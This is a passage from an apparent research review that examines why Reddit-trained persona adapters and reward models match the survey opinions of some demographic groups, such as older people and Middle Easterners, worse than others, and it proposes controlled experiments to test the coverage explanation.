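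Where Reddit's users live may matter more than their age. The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025) reports that 51.6 million of the site's 116 million daily users, or 44 per cent, are in the United States. Its figures imply that the American share was about 49 per cent a year earlier, before faster growth elsewhere reduced it. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit names machine translation into 30 languages as a major source of new users abroad. OpinionGPT was trained on posts that predate this growth, so Americans probably wrote an even larger share of them, whereas the United States is one of about sixty countries in the World Values Survey.

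This mismatch is severe, but it affects men, women, liberals, conservatives and people over 30 as well as old people, because all six groups exist worldwide. It could affect old people more than the other groups only if older people elsewhere differ from older Americans more than, say, women elsewhere differ from American women. Williams and colleagues did not check this, although the survey data would allow it.

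Middle Easterners are defined partly by country, so it matters where the people in the sample live. An English-language forum such as r/AskMiddleEast can include emigrants and their children, as well as people in the region who write English well. Haller and colleagues warn that their "Americans" are only the Americans who post on one forum, and that the same applies to their other groups. Reddit's company-wide figures do not show how many people who post on r/AskMiddleEast live in the region and how many live elsewhere.

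Education could add to the problem. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that about four in ten American graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 per cent of people with no more than a high school diploma. If Middle Eastern users are also unusually well educated, their posts would misrepresent a survey group that includes many people with little schooling. Models in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues matched better-educated people more closely across Egypt and the United States, but those models were not trained on this forum.

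A forum's members may also belong to the right demographic group but rarely discuss the subjects covered by the test. The largest set of questions is about trust and membership of organisations. Posts by older people about their childhoods would give an adapter little information about whether older people trust the courts.

### Answer order, invalid answers and starting points

The adapters for old people and Middle Easterners had unusually large order effects, at 0.30 and 0.28. To see how this could raise their distance scores, suppose an adapter ignores the question a fraction $\lambda$ of the time and picks whichever option comes last, but otherwise answers exactly as the group does. Reversing the options then moves its average answer by $\lambda$. After the researchers combine both orders, the distribution is

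$$P=(1-\lambda)P_s+\lambda E$$

where $P_s$ is the survey distribution and $E$ puts half the answers at each end of the scale. The distance from the survey is $\lambda$ times the distance between $E$ and $P_s$.

For the earlier religion question, where people split 40/30/20/10, the second distance is 0.233. An order effect of 0.30, as in the adapter for old people, would produce an error of 0.07, while the German adapter's effect of 0.17 would produce an error of 0.04. The adapter for old people would therefore score 0.03 worse, even though both adapters had perfect information about opinions.

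If this explanation is right, women, with an order effect of 0.29, and people over 30, with 0.28, should also fit badly. Williams and colleagues don't name either group, but they introduce their two examples with "such as", so the list may not be complete. The same preference for later options also produces a larger error when a group's members agree more. If a group splits 60/25/10/5, an order effect of 0.30 produces an error of 0.09 instead of 0.07.

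The number of training samples does not seem to explain the order effects. An adapter that has learned little about a group's opinions might rely more on the position of an answer, so order effects may be a result of poor coverage rather than a rival explanation. But the smallest sample did not produce the largest effect, and the men's and women's adapters had large effects with 20,000 samples each. Personas, which use Phi-3 Mini without an adapter, had effects of 0.17 to 0.23, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the preference for later options in five of the ten groups and weakened it in the other five.

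Invalid answers are a weaker candidate. The researchers discarded them, which distorts the score only if the missing answers would have differed from the valid ones. If a fraction $v$ is missing, the distance between the valid answers and the full set is

$$v\,d(P_{\text{missing}},P_{\text{valid}})$$

With a typical difference of 0.3 between missing and valid answers, the distortion is 0.034 for Middle Easterners and 0.021 for Germans. It could make a group look better or worse. Liberals had the most invalid answers, at 14.4 per cent, and old people had fewer than Americans or Latin Americans. Averages may hide larger distortions on particular questions, since every adapter gave more than 10 per cent invalid answers where the options were numbers.

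The model's answers for a group may also be far from the survey after training because they were far from it before. Suppose the unsteered model has a distance of 0.30 from Middle Easterners and 0.25 from Germans, and each adapter reduces the distance by 0.05. The model would still fit Middle Easterners worse, at 0.25 against 0.20, even though training on their Reddit posts helped as much as training on the Germans' posts. The gap would then come from Phi-3 Mini's earlier training, or from how evenly each group's answers are spread, which affects scores even when a model has no information about a group.

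Gaps can also remain when models are trained on the same number of examples for every group. Suh and colleagues trained their models this way, and Muslims and Hindus were still among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. Sampling error explained only part of the mismatch.

The personas can help separate the stages, because their answers don't depend on the Reddit forums. If old people fit worse than other groups by $g_O$ with OpinionGPT and by $g_P$ with personas, then $g_O-g_P$ is the part of the gap that appears only with the adapters. A value near zero would count against the literal version of the hypothesis. A large positive value would be consistent with it, but also with a stronger order effect in the adapter for old people. Williams and colleagues already have all the scores required for this comparison.

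A group that mixes dissimilar countries or ages is not necessarily harder to fit. As explained in the section on the Middle East, pooling countries cannot increase a model's distance. Mixing causes problems when the training text combines the countries or ages in different proportions from the survey, which is a failure of coverage.

### Text from the first stage of training

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, before anyone fine-tunes it or gives it a persona. A group's share of that text is hard to measure because web pages seldom give their writers' ages. The amount of text in each language is easier to measure, but the amount of Arabic text doesn't show how much Middle Eastern opinion the collection contains. Iranians and Turks write mostly in other languages, and an Arabic news report may contain no opinions.

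The closest parallel with detailed figures is a study of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for it in 12 open collections of training text. The share of documents was highest in RedPajama-v2, at 0.18 per cent. It was 0.007 per cent in the original RedPajama and 0.0009 per cent, or about one document in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

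Even these shares may be too high. Three native speakers judged a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of the variety in 45 per cent of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent. Among documents given a probability above 90 per cent, they found such features in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some text that resembled the variety came from companies' social media accounts.

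Filtering made the shortage worse. The makers of C4 removed pages containing any word on a block list. The published totals imply that this removed 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those the classifier had identified as African American Language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for text quality and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with White Americans than African American Language.

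A training collection can lose a group's own writing while keeping, or even gaining, text that imitates the group. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. More text of that kind would make a group seem better covered, but could make a model reproduce the group's opinions less accurately. The same could happen with older people if younger writers wrote much of the text about them.

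Microsoft got strong results from a model as small as Phi-3 Mini by carefully selecting its training text, so filtering is a plausible cause of gaps in what the model learned. However, Deas and colleagues didn't examine Phi-3's training text or measure any model's opinions. Their results show that coverage can be very uneven at this stage, but not how much of a model's error on surveys this causes.

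Results from larger models suggest that training data does not explain the whole problem. GPT-5.4 came much closer to public opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when asked to predict it than in its default answers, so its training had covered something about these countries that those answers did not express.

### The people who rate the answers

Groups can also be missing from the people who provide human feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings, had almost no raters over 65. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that such a shortage might explain why OpenAI's later models matched older people's opinions poorly, but the base models, which were trained without human feedback, had a larger age gap.

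Adding the missing raters might also change less than one would hope. Suppose 40 per cent of younger raters and 70 per cent of older ones prefer answer B to answer A. With no older raters, B wins 40 per cent of the comparisons. If older people make up 22 per cent of the raters, it wins

$$0.78\times0.40+0.22\times0.70\approx0.47$$

A model that always gives the answer most raters prefer chooses A in both cases. The older raters would have no effect on this answer, even though they would be present in the data in their proper proportion. To reproduce their opinions, the model would need to learn which raters preferred which answer, or preserve the split between answers instead of always giving the most popular one.

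Reward models give a more direct view of this stage, because they learn their scores from people's ratings. *Reward Model Perspectives* compares the preferences of seven open reward models with the opinions of the 60 groups in OpinionQA, using 493 questions whose answers have an order. Each model gives every answer *c* a score $r(q,c)$, and the study turns the scores into a distribution:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_j e^{r(q,j)}}$$

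The seven models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well, while people with strong ideological views and some religious groups ranked badly. Santurkar and colleagues found nearly the reverse in OpenAI's models, which tilted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, so human feedback does not favour the same groups in every model.

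The seven models largely matched the same groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 over all groups, 0.8 for age groups and 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. If the rankings depended on who rated the replies, models trained on different people's ratings should have less similar rankings. However, three of the models come from one project, OpenAssistant, which may account for some of the similarity.

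The study's strong agreement on income could also result from the formula, which gives nearly even distributions when the scores are close together. Scores of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.3 become 32, 26, 23 and 19 per cent. Multiplying all four by ten keeps the order of preference but gives 84, 11, 4 and 1 per cent. Reward models with closely spaced scores would all rank groups by how evenly their answers are spread, and people on low incomes have the most evenly spread answers of any income group. The models would therefore agree on income even if they had learned nothing about the opinions of poor Americans.

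The closeness of the match depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a separate set of ratings from people whose backgrounds are known, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. The spacing of the models' scores could explain this difference too, because widely spaced scores concentrate the distribution on one or two answers, which matches poorly when people disagree.

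### What an experiment would have to change

All the evidence so far compares groups that differ in many ways at once. Middle Easterners differ from Germans in their forum, their languages, how many countries they come from, how much they agree with one another and how far Phi-3 Mini was from their opinions before steering. With only ten groups, even a correlation of 0.6 between Reddit coverage and fit could easily be due to chance.

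Work on political bias offers a better study design. According to Williams and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) used left- and right-leaning text from Reddit and news outlets to move language models towards either side. Because the researchers chose the text, a difference between the resulting models is evidence about its effect. Williams and colleagues report that Weeber and colleagues (2026) did the same with political manifestos. Both studies changed the content of the training text, but to test the coverage hypothesis, researchers would also need to vary how much of the text comes from one group.

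The closest test for the Middle East is the earlier comparison between LLaMA-2 and AceGPT, a version of LLaMA-2 with further Arabic training. AceGPT matched Egyptians better than LLaMA-2 did in Arabic, but not in English. AceGPT's developers also adapted it to Arab culture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

A cleaner experiment would keep the total amount of text fixed and change only the share by older people. It would have to score younger people too, as these invented distances show:

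| Share of text by older people | Case A: older | Case A: younger | Case B: older | Case B: younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The match with older people improves in both cases. In case A, the model's answers move closer to those of older people and further from those of younger people, as expected if it is learning how the two groups' opinions differ. In case B, its answers move closer to both groups by the same amount, so the older people's posts may just be better material for learning to answer surveys. Researchers who scored only older people could easily mistake case B for proof that coverage was the problem.

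Experiments should vary the number of posts separately from who wrote them. For r/AskOldPeople, researchers could train adapters on 2,000, 5,000 and 15,500 posts by the same mix of people. They could then hold the number at 5,000 and compare posts by people in their forties with posts by people over 65, where posters give their age. For the Middle East, they could compare posts by residents and emigrants, or posts in Arabic and English. Training an adapter takes little compute, but researchers would need several runs with different random samples, because two adapters trained on equally good text will not give identical answers.

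If training on more posts by people over 65 moved the model's answers closer to that group's but not to everyone else's, that would directly support Williams and colleagues' explanation. A null result would be harder to interpret, because Robbani found that a small model can hold information about a group that barely affects its answers. An adapter could therefore learn more about older people without changing the model's survey answers. Measuring the model's internal activity as well as its answers would help distinguish this from a failure to learn.
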